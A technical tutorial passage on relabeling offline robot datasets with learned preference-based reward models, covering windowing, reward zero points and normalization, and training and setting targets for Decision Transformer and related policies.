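After the reward model has passed its tests, a short program can relabel the whole dataset. Several choices in that program affect which episodes get high returns, and most of them don't change the reward model's measured accuracy.

### The relabeling loop

The program below works for a single reward model or an ensemble. $H$ is the number of steps the reward model receives at a time, and a Markovian model has $H = 1$.

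```
# 1. Score every step
for each trajectory with steps 1 to T:
    for t = 1 to T:
        start  = max(1, t - H + 1)
        window = states and actions from step start to step t
        for each reward model m:
            raw[m] at step t = reward that m outputs for the
                               last step of the window

# 2. Combine the models
for each reward model m:
    rescale raw[m], using constants computed over the whole dataset
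for every step of every trajectory:
    reward = average of the rescaled raw[m] over all models

# 3. Set the zero point
for every step of every trajectory:
    reward = reward + c

# 4. Compute the returns-to-go
for each trajectory:
    togo[T + 1] = 0
    for t = T down to 1:
        togo[t] = reward[t] + togo[t + 1]
```

With $H = 3$, the first five windows contain step 1, steps 1–2, steps 1–3, steps 2–4 and steps 3–5. The program keeps only the last reward from each window. Kim and colleagues describe this sliding window for Preference Transformer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues use one for PrefMoE, whose router computes new expert weights for every window.

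The first $H - 1$ steps of an episode have too little history to fill the window. A causal transformer can handle this because it outputs a reward at every position of a training clip, so it has learned from histories of every length from 1 to $H$. The program should pass it the short window unpadded, with positions numbered from 1. Padding the window with zeros would give the model inputs unlike its training data, unless a mask hides the zeros. Many datasets also store their episodes end to end in one long array. If the window reaches back past the start of an episode, the episode's first rewards can depend on the end of the previous one.

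A sliding window is slow because relabeling 1 million steps with a 200-step window means running up to 200 million steps through the model. Cutting each episode into 200-step blocks and keeping every output takes a two-hundredth of the computation, but it can distort the rewards, as a later example shows.

The returns-to-go are computed last because they depend on all the earlier steps. Tu and colleagues follow this order in *Code for In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, which has separate commands for relabeling and for building the trajectory dataset. Anyone who changes the rewards has to run the second command again, or the policy will train on old returns.

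Held-out accuracy is worth measuring again after the loop finishes, this time by summing the stored rewards over each held-out clip. These sums can differ from the model's scores during testing, partly because a sliding window can include steps from before the clip began. If accuracy was 85% before relabeling and is 70% afterward, something went wrong in the loop. This check can't detect a badly chosen $c$, though, because both clips in a pair have the same length.

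### Choosing the zero point

Comparisons of equal-length clips can't settle the zero point of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models with preferences, describes a simpler case, in which each item gets a single score and an added constant always cancels. Here the constant enters once per step. If two segments have $n_1$ and $n_0$ steps and reward sums $S_1$ and $S_0$, adding $c$ to every reward changes the difference between the sums to

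$$(S_1 + n_1 c) - (S_0 + n_0 c) = (S_1 - S_0) + (n_1 - n_0)\,c$$

The last term disappears for clips of equal length, but not for whole episodes of different lengths.

Take episode A, with 400 steps at a reward of 0.4 each, and episode B, with 1,000 steps at 0.2 each. Their returns are 160 and 200, and subtracting 0.3 from every reward makes them 40 and −100. The order reverses at

$$c^* = -\frac{R_B - R_A}{T_B - T_A} = -\frac{200 - 160}{1000 - 400} \approx -0.067$$

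where $R$ is an episode's return and $T$ its length. So a shift of only 0.067 per step is enough to change which episode a return-conditioned policy treats as the better one.

This happens because an episode that ends early implicitly gets a reward of zero for every step it never took. Adding a constant $c$ changes only the rewards of the steps that exist, so the choice of $c$ determines how an ordinary step compares with having finished. Finishing early means that a hopper has fallen, but it may mean that a robot in a maze has reached its goal.

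If every episode has the same length, the constant $c$ shifts all returns-to-go at a given step equally, so the episodes keep their order and the user only has to shift the target return. When episode lengths differ, the problem is more serious for a return-conditioned policy, because the return-to-go is its only information about which recorded behavior was good. Adding $c$ to every reward adds $c$ times the number of remaining steps to the return-to-go. If $c$ is large, the input becomes mostly a countdown to the end of the episode and contains little information about how well the robot is moving. Temporal-difference methods have a related problem when episodes can end early, as Gao and colleagues found with negative rewards on the hopper and walker tasks.

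Episodes average about 840 steps in the Walker2d medium dataset and 620 in Hopper medium-expert, based on the trajectory counts that Tu and colleagues list. Both averages are below the 1,000-step limit, so the constant matters in both datasets.

The simplest remedy is to choose the constant based on the task. If ending early means failure, shifting the rewards so that the lowest is zero ensures that extra steps never reduce the return. If ending early means success, shifting them so that the highest is zero ensures that extra steps never raise it. When an episode can end either way, as when a robot either reaches the goal or falls into a pit, no single constant works for both outcomes, and the last step needs its own bonus or penalty.

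A second remedy uses the ranking of 20 whole episodes from the earlier checks. Each pair that differs in length puts a limit on $c$. If a person prefers the 400-step episode in the example to the 1,000-step one, $c$ must be below −0.067. A short program can try a range of values and keep the one that agrees with the most pairs. Fitting a single number takes only a few episodes, but they should include both short good ones and long bad ones.

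Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, written for a library that trains language models, describes another approach. It adds a term to the reward model's loss, with a recommended weight of 0.01, that pulls the average reward toward zero. This keeps the zero point consistent between training runs, which makes separately trained models easier to compare. However, an average step is then worth zero, the same as having finished the episode. This is a bad choice for a hopper, because any stretch of below-average hopping would lower the return, and falling would keep it from dropping further. The rewards therefore still need a task-specific shift after centering.

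### The importance weights that relabeling drops

Preference Transformer has a different problem. During training, it scores a clip by a weighted sum of rewards, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$, but relabeling stores only $\hat r_t$. The weights add up to 1, so the score of a clip with $H$ steps can be split into two parts:

$$\sum_t w_t \hat r_t = \bar r + \sum_t \left(w_t - \tfrac{1}{H}\right)\left(\hat r_t - \bar r\right)$$

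Here $\bar r$ is the clip's average reward. The second part is positive when the heavily weighted steps have above-average rewards and negative when they have below-average ones. Adding up the stored rewards gives $\bar r$ times the clip's length and loses the second part.

In the earlier example with the can, A's rewards are 0, 0 and 3, and B's are 2, 2 and 0. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, A scores 2.4 and B scores 0.4. Their average rewards are 1 and 1.33, so the second parts of the scores are 1.4 and −0.93. Plain sums omit the second parts and rank B above A, 4 to 3. A return-conditioned policy with a high target return would therefore imitate B, where the arm stopped short of the can.

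This is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result. Ren and Xie make the related, more general point that forcing a goal defined on whole trajectories into a sum of rewards can change what is being optimized. How much this matters in practice depends on how uneven the weights are. The maze plots from Kim and colleagues are a reason for concern because the weight spiked both at a useful turn and at a flip. In such cases, the part lost without the weights raises the scores of good clips and lowers those of bad ones, so the plain sums separate them less clearly. But the rewards without weights still gave the best IQL scores on AntMaze, so the loss can't always be serious.

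Kim and colleagues mention using the weights in reinforcement learning only as future work, for example to weight the updates in Q-learning. A more direct option for a return-conditioned policy is to store weighted rewards. Each recorded step falls inside several windows, so the program could average the step's weight over those windows, multiply the average by $H$ and by the step's reward, and store the result. In the example, A's rewards would become 0, 0 and 7.2, and B's would become 0.6, 0.6 and 0. The sums, 7.2 and 1.2, are back in the right order.

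These importance weights depend on later steps, but they can be computed because a recorded trajectory contains those steps. The weighted rewards suit a return-conditioned policy better than a temporal-difference method, which would treat a later event as if it had been known when the action was taken. This approach would need testing before anyone relied on it. A history-dependent model without importance weights, such as the LSTM or PrefMoE, is a safer choice.

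### Episodes longer than the training clips

Labelers compare clips of 50 to 200 steps, but an episode can last 1,000. Because of this mismatch, the Preference Transformer reward repeated every 200 steps in a 712-step hopper episode that Tu and colleagues plotted.

A model trained on 200-step clips learns useful position codes only for positions 1 to 200, so passing in the whole episode would use codes it never learned. Tu and colleagues describe cutting the episode into 200-step pieces as a way around this, and they attribute the repeating pattern to the cuts. After each cut, the history is empty and the position count restarts at 1.

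That explains when the pattern repeats, but not why the reward depends on position. A likely reason is that comparisons also can't determine the part of the reward that depends only on position. Suppose the model adds an amount $b_t$ to the reward at position $t$, whatever the robot is doing. If the model scores clips by plain sums, both clips gain the same total, $b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_H$, so the difference between their scores doesn't change. The reward could climb from −1 to 1 over every clip without changing any predicted preference. When a program relabels in blocks, that climb repeats every 200 steps. In Preference Transformer the cancellation is only approximate, because the weights differ between clips. Tu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

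A sliding window fixes most of the problem. From step $H$ onward, every stored reward comes from the last position in the window, so $b_t$ is constant and the choice of zero point can absorb it. The first $H - 1$ steps keep their own values of $b_t$, but these are the same in every episode that lasts at least $H - 1$ steps.

This also weakens one piece of evidence against history-dependent rewards. Kim and colleagues prescribe a sliding window, while the repeating curve comes from relabeling in blocks. If Tu and colleagues also relabeled their training data in blocks, their comparison, which favored a Markovian network, measured the effect of cutting trajectories into blocks as well as that of the reward model.

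The mismatch is easy to introduce by accident. SMARTLab Purdue's PrefMMT code, which builds on the Preference Transformer code, has separate settings for the lengths of the training clips and the relabeling window. The right window also varies by dataset. Tu and colleagues report that the crowd-labeled clips have 200 steps for locomotion but 50 for the Adroit hand. A window shorter than the training clips is safe but gives up some history, while a longer one uses positions the model never learned.

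One way to check for this problem is to average the stored reward at each step number over all episodes that run to the time limit. Once the robots are moving, different episodes do different things at the same step, so the average should change smoothly. Sudden jumps at steps 201, 401, 601 and 801 mean that the program relabeled in blocks of 200.

### Scale and normalization

Comparisons determine the scale of the learned rewards but not their zero point. Noisy labels shrink that scale, and longer training inflates it. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how episodes rank by return, so a plain Decision Transformer only needs its target return multiplied by the same number. Temporal-difference methods are more sensitive to scale because their hyperparameters work best with rewards of a certain size.

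Kim and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to make IQL training more stable. The formula in their appendix is

$$r' = T_{\max} \times \frac{\hat r - R_{\max}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum episode length, and $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the returns of the best and worst trajectories. This must be a misprint, because it subtracts the return of a whole episode from the reward of a single step. With returns between 100 and 400 and a limit of 1,000 steps, a reward of 0.3 becomes −1,332.3 and a reward of 0.5 becomes −1,331.7. Every step would have a huge penalty, and on tasks that end when the robot falls, the shortest episodes would have the highest returns.

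The intended formula probably leaves out the subtraction. d3rlpy, an offline reinforcement learning library, includes a version that divides each reward by $R_{\max} - R_{\min}$ without subtracting anything from the reward. Multiplying the results by $T_{\max}$ turns the two rewards above into 1.0 and 1.67. Anyone reproducing Preference Transformer should take the normalization from the released code and print a few relabeled rewards before training.

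Other kinds of normalization also move the zero point, often without the user noticing. d3rlpy has a second option that maps the lowest reward in the dataset to 0 and the highest to 1. This makes every reward non-negative, but the zero point then depends on a single step. In the earlier example, episode A has 400 steps at 0.4 and episode B has 1,000 steps at 0.2. After normalization, A ranks higher if the lowest reward in the dataset is 0.1, but B ranks higher if one strange prediction lowers that minimum to 0.

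| Normalization | What becomes zero | Higher-ranked episode in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the range of returns | No change | B, as before |
| Map the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 | The lowest reward in the dataset | B if the lowest reward is below 0.067, otherwise A |
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation | The average reward | A, if the dataset contains only these two episodes |

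With an ensemble, one must also decide whether to normalize rewards before or after averaging them. Tu and colleagues found that their reward models gave nearly the same reward to very different steps. For example, the raw learned reward was almost flat over the first 100 steps of the worst episode in HalfCheetah medium-expert. Averaging three models' rewards and then normalizing made the differences larger, but it also magnified the errors, especially rewards that were too high. Tu and colleagues therefore normalize each model's rewards separately and then average them, which they call ensemble normalization.

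Each model's rewards should be rescaled before they are averaged, because models with a wider range of outputs otherwise dominate the average. Suppose one model gives steps X and Y rewards of 0.9 and −0.9, while the other two give them 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.37 and −0.17, so X ranks higher even though two of the three models give Y the higher reward. If each model's rewards are first rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the averages are −0.33 and 0.33, and Y ranks higher. A wide range may only mean that a model trained for longer, so giving each model equal weight is usually reasonable.

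The benefit of ensemble normalization depended heavily on the policy. Over nine locomotion datasets with crowd labels, it raised the average scores of two temporal-difference methods, IQL from 73.3 to 74.2 (1.3%) and TD3BC from 51.9 to 64.1 (23.5%). The scores without normalization match those that Tu and colleagues took from the Uni-RLHF benchmark, so some of the difference may come from how the two groups implemented the algorithms. The 1.3% gain for IQL is too small to rule that out. The average for Tu and colleagues' own hybrid of a Decision Transformer and a value function rose from 80.3 to 82.9.

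The averages also hide large gains and losses on individual datasets. In a simpler version of the hybrid, where the value function's influence stayed constant during training, normalization raised the score on hopper-medium-replay from 84.5 to 95.6 but lowered it on walker2d-medium-replay from 79.3 to 65.4. Tu and colleagues do not report testing ensemble normalization with a plain Decision Transformer.

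Normalizing the rewards may help TD3BC more than IQL because it shifts their zero point, not because it changes their scale. TD3BC divides its estimated values by their average size to balance them against its penalty for departing from the recorded actions. If two actions have values of 10 and 12, the difference is 18% of the average. If a constant in the reward raises the values to 110 and 112, the difference falls below 2%, and the policy mostly copies the data. Normalization that removes the constant would restore the relative difference. Tu and colleagues don't separate the effects of zero point and scale, so this is only a plausible reading of their results.

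When Tu and colleagues applied the same normalization to the true rewards, the hybrid policy performed significantly worse. They suspect that normalizing precise rewards makes the value estimates less accurate. Shifting the zero point could also be responsible. The hand-coded reward for the hopper and walker includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, and subtracting the average would cancel much of it. They don't define the normalization they apply to each model, so it isn't clear whether it subtracts the average. True rewards usually have a meaningful zero point, and there is little reason to move it.

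### Binary labels without a reward model

Binary reward labeling avoids most of these decisions by leaving out the reward model. It gives every step of a preferred clip a reward of 1 and every step of a rejected clip a reward of −1. If two clips tie, both can get 0. Any offline algorithm can then train on the labeled clips.

The rule follows from the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes all the rewards in a preferred clip upward equally. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no step appears in more than one comparison, the rewards that make the labels most probable are 1 throughout the preferred clip and −1 throughout the other. A reward model's outputs differ from these values only because it has to give similar steps similar rewards across many clips.

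Treating each clip as its own short trajectory avoids all four problems. The clips have the same length, so adding a constant to every reward can't change their order. There are no importance weights to lose and no window to mismatch, and the scale is fixed. For a Decision Transformer, a preferred 200-step clip starts with a return-to-go of 200 and a rejected one with −200. Requesting a return of 200 means asking the policy to act as the robots did in the preferred clips.

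However, the rewards no longer distinguish good moments from bad ones within a clip, and a poor clip that beat a worse one counts as fully good. Randomly sampled clips also overlap. With 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips from a dataset of 1 million steps, about 19% of the steps appear in two or more clips and may get opposite labels. About 45% appear in no clip, so the policy never trains on them.

Leaving out unlabeled trajectories can hurt performance. When Tu and colleagues trained their hybrid policy only on the data in the preference dataset, its average locomotion score fell from 82.9 to 73.4. On hopper-medium-replay it fell from 92.5 to 49.0, while on hopper-medium it stayed at 90.7. Those runs used learned rewards, so they show the effect of discarding unlabeled trajectories but not the effect of binary labels.

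Binary labels also provide a baseline for a full relabeling run. Training the same Decision Transformer on them takes little extra work, and the difference in performance shows how much the reward model and the unlabeled footage add beyond imitating the preferred clips.

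## Training the return-conditioned policy and setting its target

Training a Decision Transformer on relabeled data differs from training it on true rewards only in the returns-to-go; the network still learns to predict the recorded actions. The learned rewards determine which recorded actions are paired with high returns, and they set the scale on which the user later requests a return. Errors in these rewards can therefore do harm both during training and when the policy runs.

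### How reward errors reach the policy

An error in one reward changes the return-to-go at that step and at every earlier step of the same episode. If the reward model overrates step 300 by 5 points, the returns-to-go at steps 1 to 300 are 5 points too high, and those from step 301 onward are unaffected. Other episodes change only if the model makes the same mistake in them. In a temporal-difference method, the error also raises the value of every state in any episode from which the agent could reach the overrated step.

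Errors in the learned reward that vary randomly from step to step mostly cancel out in the return. If they are independent and typically about 0.5 in size, the total over 1,000 steps is off by about 16, while a real difference of 0.1 per step between two episodes adds up to 100. Errors that are always in the same direction accumulate, so if the reward model overrates shuffling by 0.1 per step, the return for a 1,000-step episode of shuffling is 100 too high.

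In Tu and colleagues' toy problem, the reward model assigns a reward of 3 instead of 2 to the step from state 4 to state 5. This example shows how one error affects the two kinds of policy. The other rewards below are illustrative.

| Path | Recorded | True rewards | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→3→5 | yes | 1 + 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1→4→6 | yes | 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2→4→5 | yes | 2 + 2 | 4 | 5 |
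| 2→4→6 | yes | 2 + 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1→4→5 | no | 0.5 + 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Tu and colleagues suppose that labelers made four comparisons, preferring 1→3→5 to both 1→4→6 and 2→4→6, and 2→4→5 to both 1→4→6 and 1→3→5. The true and learned returns both agree with all four labels, so the reward model looks perfect. No comparison could include 1→4→5, because nobody recorded that path.

A temporal-difference method gives state 4 a value of 3, the value of the better of its two continuations. Moving from state 1 to state 4 is then worth 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, while moving to state 3 is worth 1 + 2 = 3. Its policy therefore takes 1→4→5 and earns a true return of 2.5. A return-conditioned policy has learned only that moving from state 1 to state 3 led to a return of 3 and moving to state 4 led to a return of 0.5. With a target of 3, it takes 1→3→5 and earns 3.

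This protection depends on the target return. The highest learned return in the dataset, 5, comes from an episode that began in state 2. If the user requests a return of 5 from state 1, the dataset has no example to match, so the network has to extrapolate.

### The price of weak stitching

The same caution hurts performance when no recorded episode is good from start to finish. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2023) measured this effect with true rewards in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*. They recorded 100 episodes of random movement on a six-by-six grid and made sure none was near-optimal. The temporal-difference method CQL scored 40.0, and the Decision Transformer scored 15.9. They also removed growing shares of the best episodes from a hopper medium-replay dataset. CQL generally beat the best remaining episode, but the Decision Transformer never did.

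Their remedy, the Q-learning Decision Transformer (QDT), changes the returns-to-go and leaves the rewards alone. It first trains CQL on the dataset to get a value $\hat V(s)$ for each state. It then works backward through every episode with

$$R_t = r_t + \max\left(R_{t+1},\ \hat V(s_{t+1})\right)$$

If an agent reached a promising state and then acted poorly, the state's value replaces the low return that followed, so the steps leading to that state get credit for the return the agent could have achieved. A standard Decision Transformer then trains on the relabeled returns.

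The table gives normalized scores for three mazes with a reward only at the goal. CQL discounts future rewards, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size. CQL's value estimates were therefore often too low to replace the undiscounted returns. In the last column, the returns-to-go are also discounted.

| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | QDT | QDT with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
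| U-shaped | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

With learned rewards, this repair can bring back the problem that return conditioning avoided. In the toy problem, the recording 1→4→6 passes through state 4, which has a learned value of 3. QDT therefore raises the recording's return-to-go at state 1 from 0.5 to 3.5, which exceeds the return-to-go of 3 for 1→3→5. A policy given a high target now goes to state 4, as the temporal-difference policy did.

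Yamagata and colleagues saw similar harm even with true rewards. When they withheld all reward until the end of each episode, CQL overestimated the values of most states in a walker medium-replay dataset, and QDT scored 29.6 to the Decision Transformer's 51.6. Making CQL much more pessimistic raised QDT to 46.9, still below the Decision Transformer. With a flawed reward model, extra pessimism might not be enough, because even an underestimate of the learned return could exceed the true return.

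### A Decision Transformer with a gradual Q-term

Tu and colleagues' method, In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization (DTR), tries to keep some of the protection and some of the stitching. A Decision Transformer is the policy, and alongside it they train a Q-function, a network that estimates the total reward to expect after an action. The policy minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathcal{L}_{DT} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i Q(s_i, \hat a_i), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{\mathbb{E}|Q|} \times \frac{\text{current training step}}{\text{last training step}}$$

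where $\hat a_i$ is the action the policy proposes in state $s_i$. The imitation loss $\mathcal{L}_{DT}$ is the squared error in predicting the recorded actions, plus the squared error in predicting the recorded states. The other term rewards proposed actions that have high estimated values. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ keeps the balance steady if the learned rewards change scale.

At the start of training, $\lambda$ is zero and the policy only imitates the recorded actions. If $\eta_{\max}$ is 2 and the average size of $Q$ is 100, $\lambda$ reaches 0.01 halfway through training. An action valued 10 points higher than the recorded one then lowers the loss by 0.1, which offsets a squared error of up to 0.1. By then the Q-function has had time to learn, and the policy is already close to good recorded behavior.

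The Q-function learns from several recorded steps at a time. For a window that ends at step $t$, its training target for step $i$ is

$$\text{target}_i = \hat r_i + \gamma\,\hat r_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^{t-i-1}\,\hat r_{t-1} + \gamma^{t-i}\,Q_{\text{low}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.99 and $Q_{\text{low}}$ is the lower of two networks' estimates for the policy's action at step $t$. The target adds up the learned rewards along the recording and uses an estimate only for what comes after the window. Taking the lower of two estimates guards against overestimated values. It does nothing about an overestimated reward, because each learned reward enters the sum directly.

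Setting $\eta_{\max}$ to zero gives a Decision Transformer trained on relabeled data, and a very large value gives a temporal-difference method with almost no imitation. The published settings range from 0.001 for one door-opening dataset to 3 for hopper medium-replay. Tu and colleagues tuned $\eta_{\max}$ for the best performance in each environment, which requires test runs and a true score. Someone with only a relabeled dataset would have to choose a value without either, so the published scores may overstate the performance they would get.

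DTR also takes longer to train than IQL. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, Tu and colleagues needed about ten hours to train and evaluate a locomotion policy with DTR, compared with five for IQL. Training the reward model took two minutes.

### How the policies compare

All the scores below use rewards learned from crowd labels. On locomotion, Tu and colleagues used Markovian reward models for the three policies they trained themselves. The locomotion columns average scores over hopper, walker and HalfCheetah for each type of dataset. The Q-regularized transformer, an earlier method, also adds a Q-term to a Decision Transformer, but with a constant weight.

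| Policy | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All locomotion | Adroit hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 54.6 | 51.9 | 96.0 | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| IQL | 57.5 | 64.1 | 98.2 | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Q-regularized transformer | 68.0 | 67.9 | 99.0 | 78.3 | 41.1 |
| DTR | 73.6 | 71.3 | 103.7 | 82.9 | 49.1 |

On locomotion, the plain return-conditioned policy came last. It trailed IQL by 12 points on medium-replay data, where good episodes are rare, and by only 2 or 3 points elsewhere. Weak stitching would produce this pattern. Any protection that return conditioning gave against reward errors was too small to close the gap.

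The protection may still exist, and it can be measured by comparing how much each kind of policy loses when learned rewards replace true ones. Yamagata and colleagues trained policies with true rewards on medium and medium-replay data for the same three robots. Their Decision Transformer averaged 55.6, and CQL, a temporal-difference method, averaged 70.7. In Tu and colleagues' corresponding results with learned rewards, the Decision Transformer averaged 53.2, about 2 points lower, and IQL, another temporal-difference method, averaged 60.8, about 10 points below CQL. But CQL and IQL are different algorithms, and the two groups used different code, so this is only a hint. A proper test would train one Decision Transformer and one temporal-difference method on both sets of rewards.

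Tu and colleagues took the IQL scores for locomotion from the Uni-RLHF benchmark and ran the three transformer policies with five random seeds each. The copied IQL average is probably fair, since Pang and colleagues got 72.7 when they ran IQL with a Markovian reward on the same crowd-labeled data. Improving the reward model can help about as much as changing the policy, since IQL reached 79.3 with Pang and colleagues' better diffusion reward, slightly above the Q-regularized transformer in the table.

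They also copied the scores of FTB, which uses a diffusion model to generate better trajectories than the recorded ones. FTB averaged 77.4 on locomotion, the highest of the earlier methods they list, and took about 36 hours to train.

DTR improves on the Q-regularized transformer through two modest changes. Raising the weight gradually increased the locomotion average from 78.3 to 80.3. Ensemble normalization, which rescales each reward model's outputs before averaging them, increased it from 78.3 to 79.6 on its own. Together, the two changes increased the average to 82.9 and reduced variation between seeds.

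The Adroit averages depend heavily on one task, pen-turning. The plain Decision Transformer scored highest of the four methods on both pen datasets, with 115.3 and 104.6. On the door and hammer datasets it averaged 7.0, against 8.8 for IQL, 16.6 for the Q-regularized transformer and 23.5 for DTR. One of the pen datasets contains just 25 human demonstrations, the kind of data on which imitation does well.

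Tu and colleagues suggest that DTR may do less well on the pen task because transformers stitch poorly, or because the hand-coded score doesn't match what labelers wanted. Poor stitching is unlikely to be the reason, because the plain Decision Transformer stitches even less and scored higher. On the pen dataset that mixes demonstrations with a trained policy's attempts, DTR scored 86.6, 18 points below the Decision Transformer. The Q-term may have pulled the policy away from good demonstrations there.

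### Pessimism about the learned reward

Return conditioning guards against reward errors only indirectly, by staying close to recorded episodes. A more direct approach is to assume that the learned reward is too high wherever the comparisons leave room for doubt. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a game between a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $r$. Let $V_r^\pi$ be the policy's expected total reward under $r$, and $V_r^\mu$ that of the recorded behavior. The policy maximizes $V_r^\pi - V_r^\mu$, and the reward function minimizes

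$$V_r^\pi - V_r^\mu + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\Delta_r - \Delta_{\hat r}\big|$$

Here $\Delta_r$ is the difference between the total rewards of two random recorded trajectories under $r$, $\Delta_{\hat r}$ is the same difference under the fitted reward model $\hat r$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the last term. The reward function $r$ is chosen to make the policy score poorly, with a penalty for moving $\Delta_r$ away from $\Delta_{\hat r}$.

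Stitched paths are easier to attack than recorded ones under this rule, because taking the same number of points off a stitched path changes the differences between recordings less on average. In the toy problem, lowering the rewards for 1→4 and 4→5 by 1 each takes 2 points off the stitched path. This changes only two of the four recordings, by 1 point each, so the difference between two random recordings changes by 0.5 on average. Taking 2 points off the recorded path 1→3→5 changes that recording by 2 points, and the average change in the difference is 0.75.

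Kang and Oh tested their method, APPO, on simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 scripted comparisons of 25-step clips. They chose datasets on which random or constant rewards lead to failure, so a good score depends on the labels. Over eight tasks, the average success rate was 53.9% with APPO and 49.2% with IQL, using the same Markovian reward model. The differences were much larger on some individual tasks. APPO succeeded 64.3% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, compared with 0.3% for IQL, but 26.8% of the time on a sweeping task, compared with 87.0% for IQL.

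APPO's policy relies on a value function and takes no target return, so these results don't show whether pessimism helps a Decision Transformer. A simple form of pessimism for return-conditioned policies would use the lowest return that an ensemble of reward models gives each episode. Suppose three rescaled reward models give one episode returns of 88, 90 and 92, and another 60, 110 and 120. The second episode has the higher average (96.7 against 90), but this method would rank the first higher because its minimum is 88 rather than 60. The method would need testing, because the three models can share an error and all give a return that is too high.

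### Lowering the target while the policy runs

Without a reward from the environment, the program can lower the target by subtracting the reward model's prediction at each step:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - \hat r_t$$

The alternative that Tu and colleagues chose is to subtract an equal share of the starting target at every step:

$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - \frac{\hat R_0}{T_{\max}}$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the maximum episode length. The two rules differ when the agent does badly. Suppose the target is 1,000 for 1,000 steps, and the robot stumbles through the first 100 steps, earning 0.2 per step. With the reward model, the remaining target is 980, so the policy must now average 1.09 per step, which may be more than any recorded robot achieved. With equal shares, the remaining target is 900, as if nothing had gone wrong. That number stays in a familiar range but tells the network nothing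 about progress.

Tu and colleagues lower the target by an equal amount at each step because, after normalization, good states tend to have similar rewards throughout an episode. This is reasonable for steady running but fits poorly when rewards arrive in bursts or good episodes end early. If the best maze runs take 200 steps and the limit is 1,000, their returns-to-go reach zero at step 200, when the target has fallen by only a fifth. Dividing the initial target by the typical length of the best episodes, instead of by the step limit, would match these returns better.

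Subtracting predicted rewards makes more sense in such tasks, provided that the program uses the same rescaling and zero point as during relabeling. A reward model that depends on history also needs the same window of past steps. Running a three-layer network takes little compute, so the stronger objection is that the reward model generalizes poorly. If the robot gets into an unusual position and the predicted reward is too high, the target falls too quickly, and the policy starts to imitate weaker episodes.

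### Choosing among several targets

The user also has to choose the starting target. Tu and colleagues use five targets, set at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the highest learned return in the dataset. At every step, the transformer outputs an action for each target, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. The network can process all five targets in parallel, so this takes little extra time.

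Setting the target to a multiple of the best recorded return works only if the reward has a meaningful zero point. Suppose every episode lasts 1,000 steps and returns range from 100 to 200. Half the best return is 100, which matches the worst episode, and twice the best is 400. Subtracting 0.15 from every reward leaves all comparisons unchanged but shifts the range to −50 to 50. Half the best return is now 25, which matches an above-average episode, and twice the best is 100. If every step in a maze has a negative reward and the best return is −200, doubling it gives a target of −400, which corresponds to a slower run. Using percentiles of the recorded returns, such as the 50th, 75th and 90th, avoids this problem when episodes have equal lengths. The percentiles should come from episodes that began in similar situations, since a return that is easy to reach from one starting state may be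 impossible from another.

The Q-function was trained on the same learned rewards as the policy, so it can't correct errors in those rewards. In the toy problem, it assigns 3.5 to the move from 1 to 4 and 3 to the move from 1 to 3. If any of the five targets leads the transformer to propose going to 4, the agent goes there and follows the stitched path. The imitation loss makes such proposals less likely, but a low target can still produce them because low-return recordings include the move to 4.

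A plain Decision Transformer has no Q-function for choosing the target return. The user can fit one for this purpose, or run the policy a few times with each candidate target and have a person compare the results. For example, four runs at each of five targets would give the person 20 episodes to watch.

### What goes wrong when the target is too high

In principle, a return-conditioned policy reweights the recorded actions. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the ideal version with Bayes' rule:

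$$\beta_R(a \mid x) = \frac{f(R \mid x, a)}{f(R \mid x)}\,\beta(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the history so far, $\beta(a \mid x)$ is how often the recorded agents took action $a$ after that history, and $f$ is how likely a return of $R$ was after that history and action. Suppose the agents turned left 80% of the time and right 20%, and a return of 100 followed 5% of the left turns and 40% of the right turns. A return of 100 then occurred in 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 12% of cases, and right turns account for 8 of those 12 percentage points. Requesting a return of 100 therefore raises the chance of turning right from 20% to 8/12, or about 67%.

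If no recorded episode has a return of 300, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the formula is undefined. The trained network still outputs an action, which depends on how the network extrapolates. Sometimes this works, as when Chen and colleagues' agent beat the best recorded episode on Seaquest, but we can't tell from the training data in advance whether it will.

With learned rewards, the episodes with the highest returns are more likely to be overrated, so a high target can be a problem even within the recorded range. If true returns and the reward model's errors in them are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10, an episode's true return is on average only half as far above the mean as its learned return. An episode with a learned return 40 points above the mean would typically be about 20 points better than average. A target slightly below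 the maximum, such as the 90th percentile, draws on more episodes and relies less on the most overrated ones. This is a statistical argument that none of the experiments here tested.

A policy's return can also miss a target that looks reasonable. Wachi and colleagues plotted results for a Decision Transformer that takes a second target, the total safety cost it may incur. The policy exceeded the cost target on some tasks, stayed far below it on others, and did both on one task, depending on the value requested. These policies used recorded rewards and costs, so a reward model didn't cause the mismatch.

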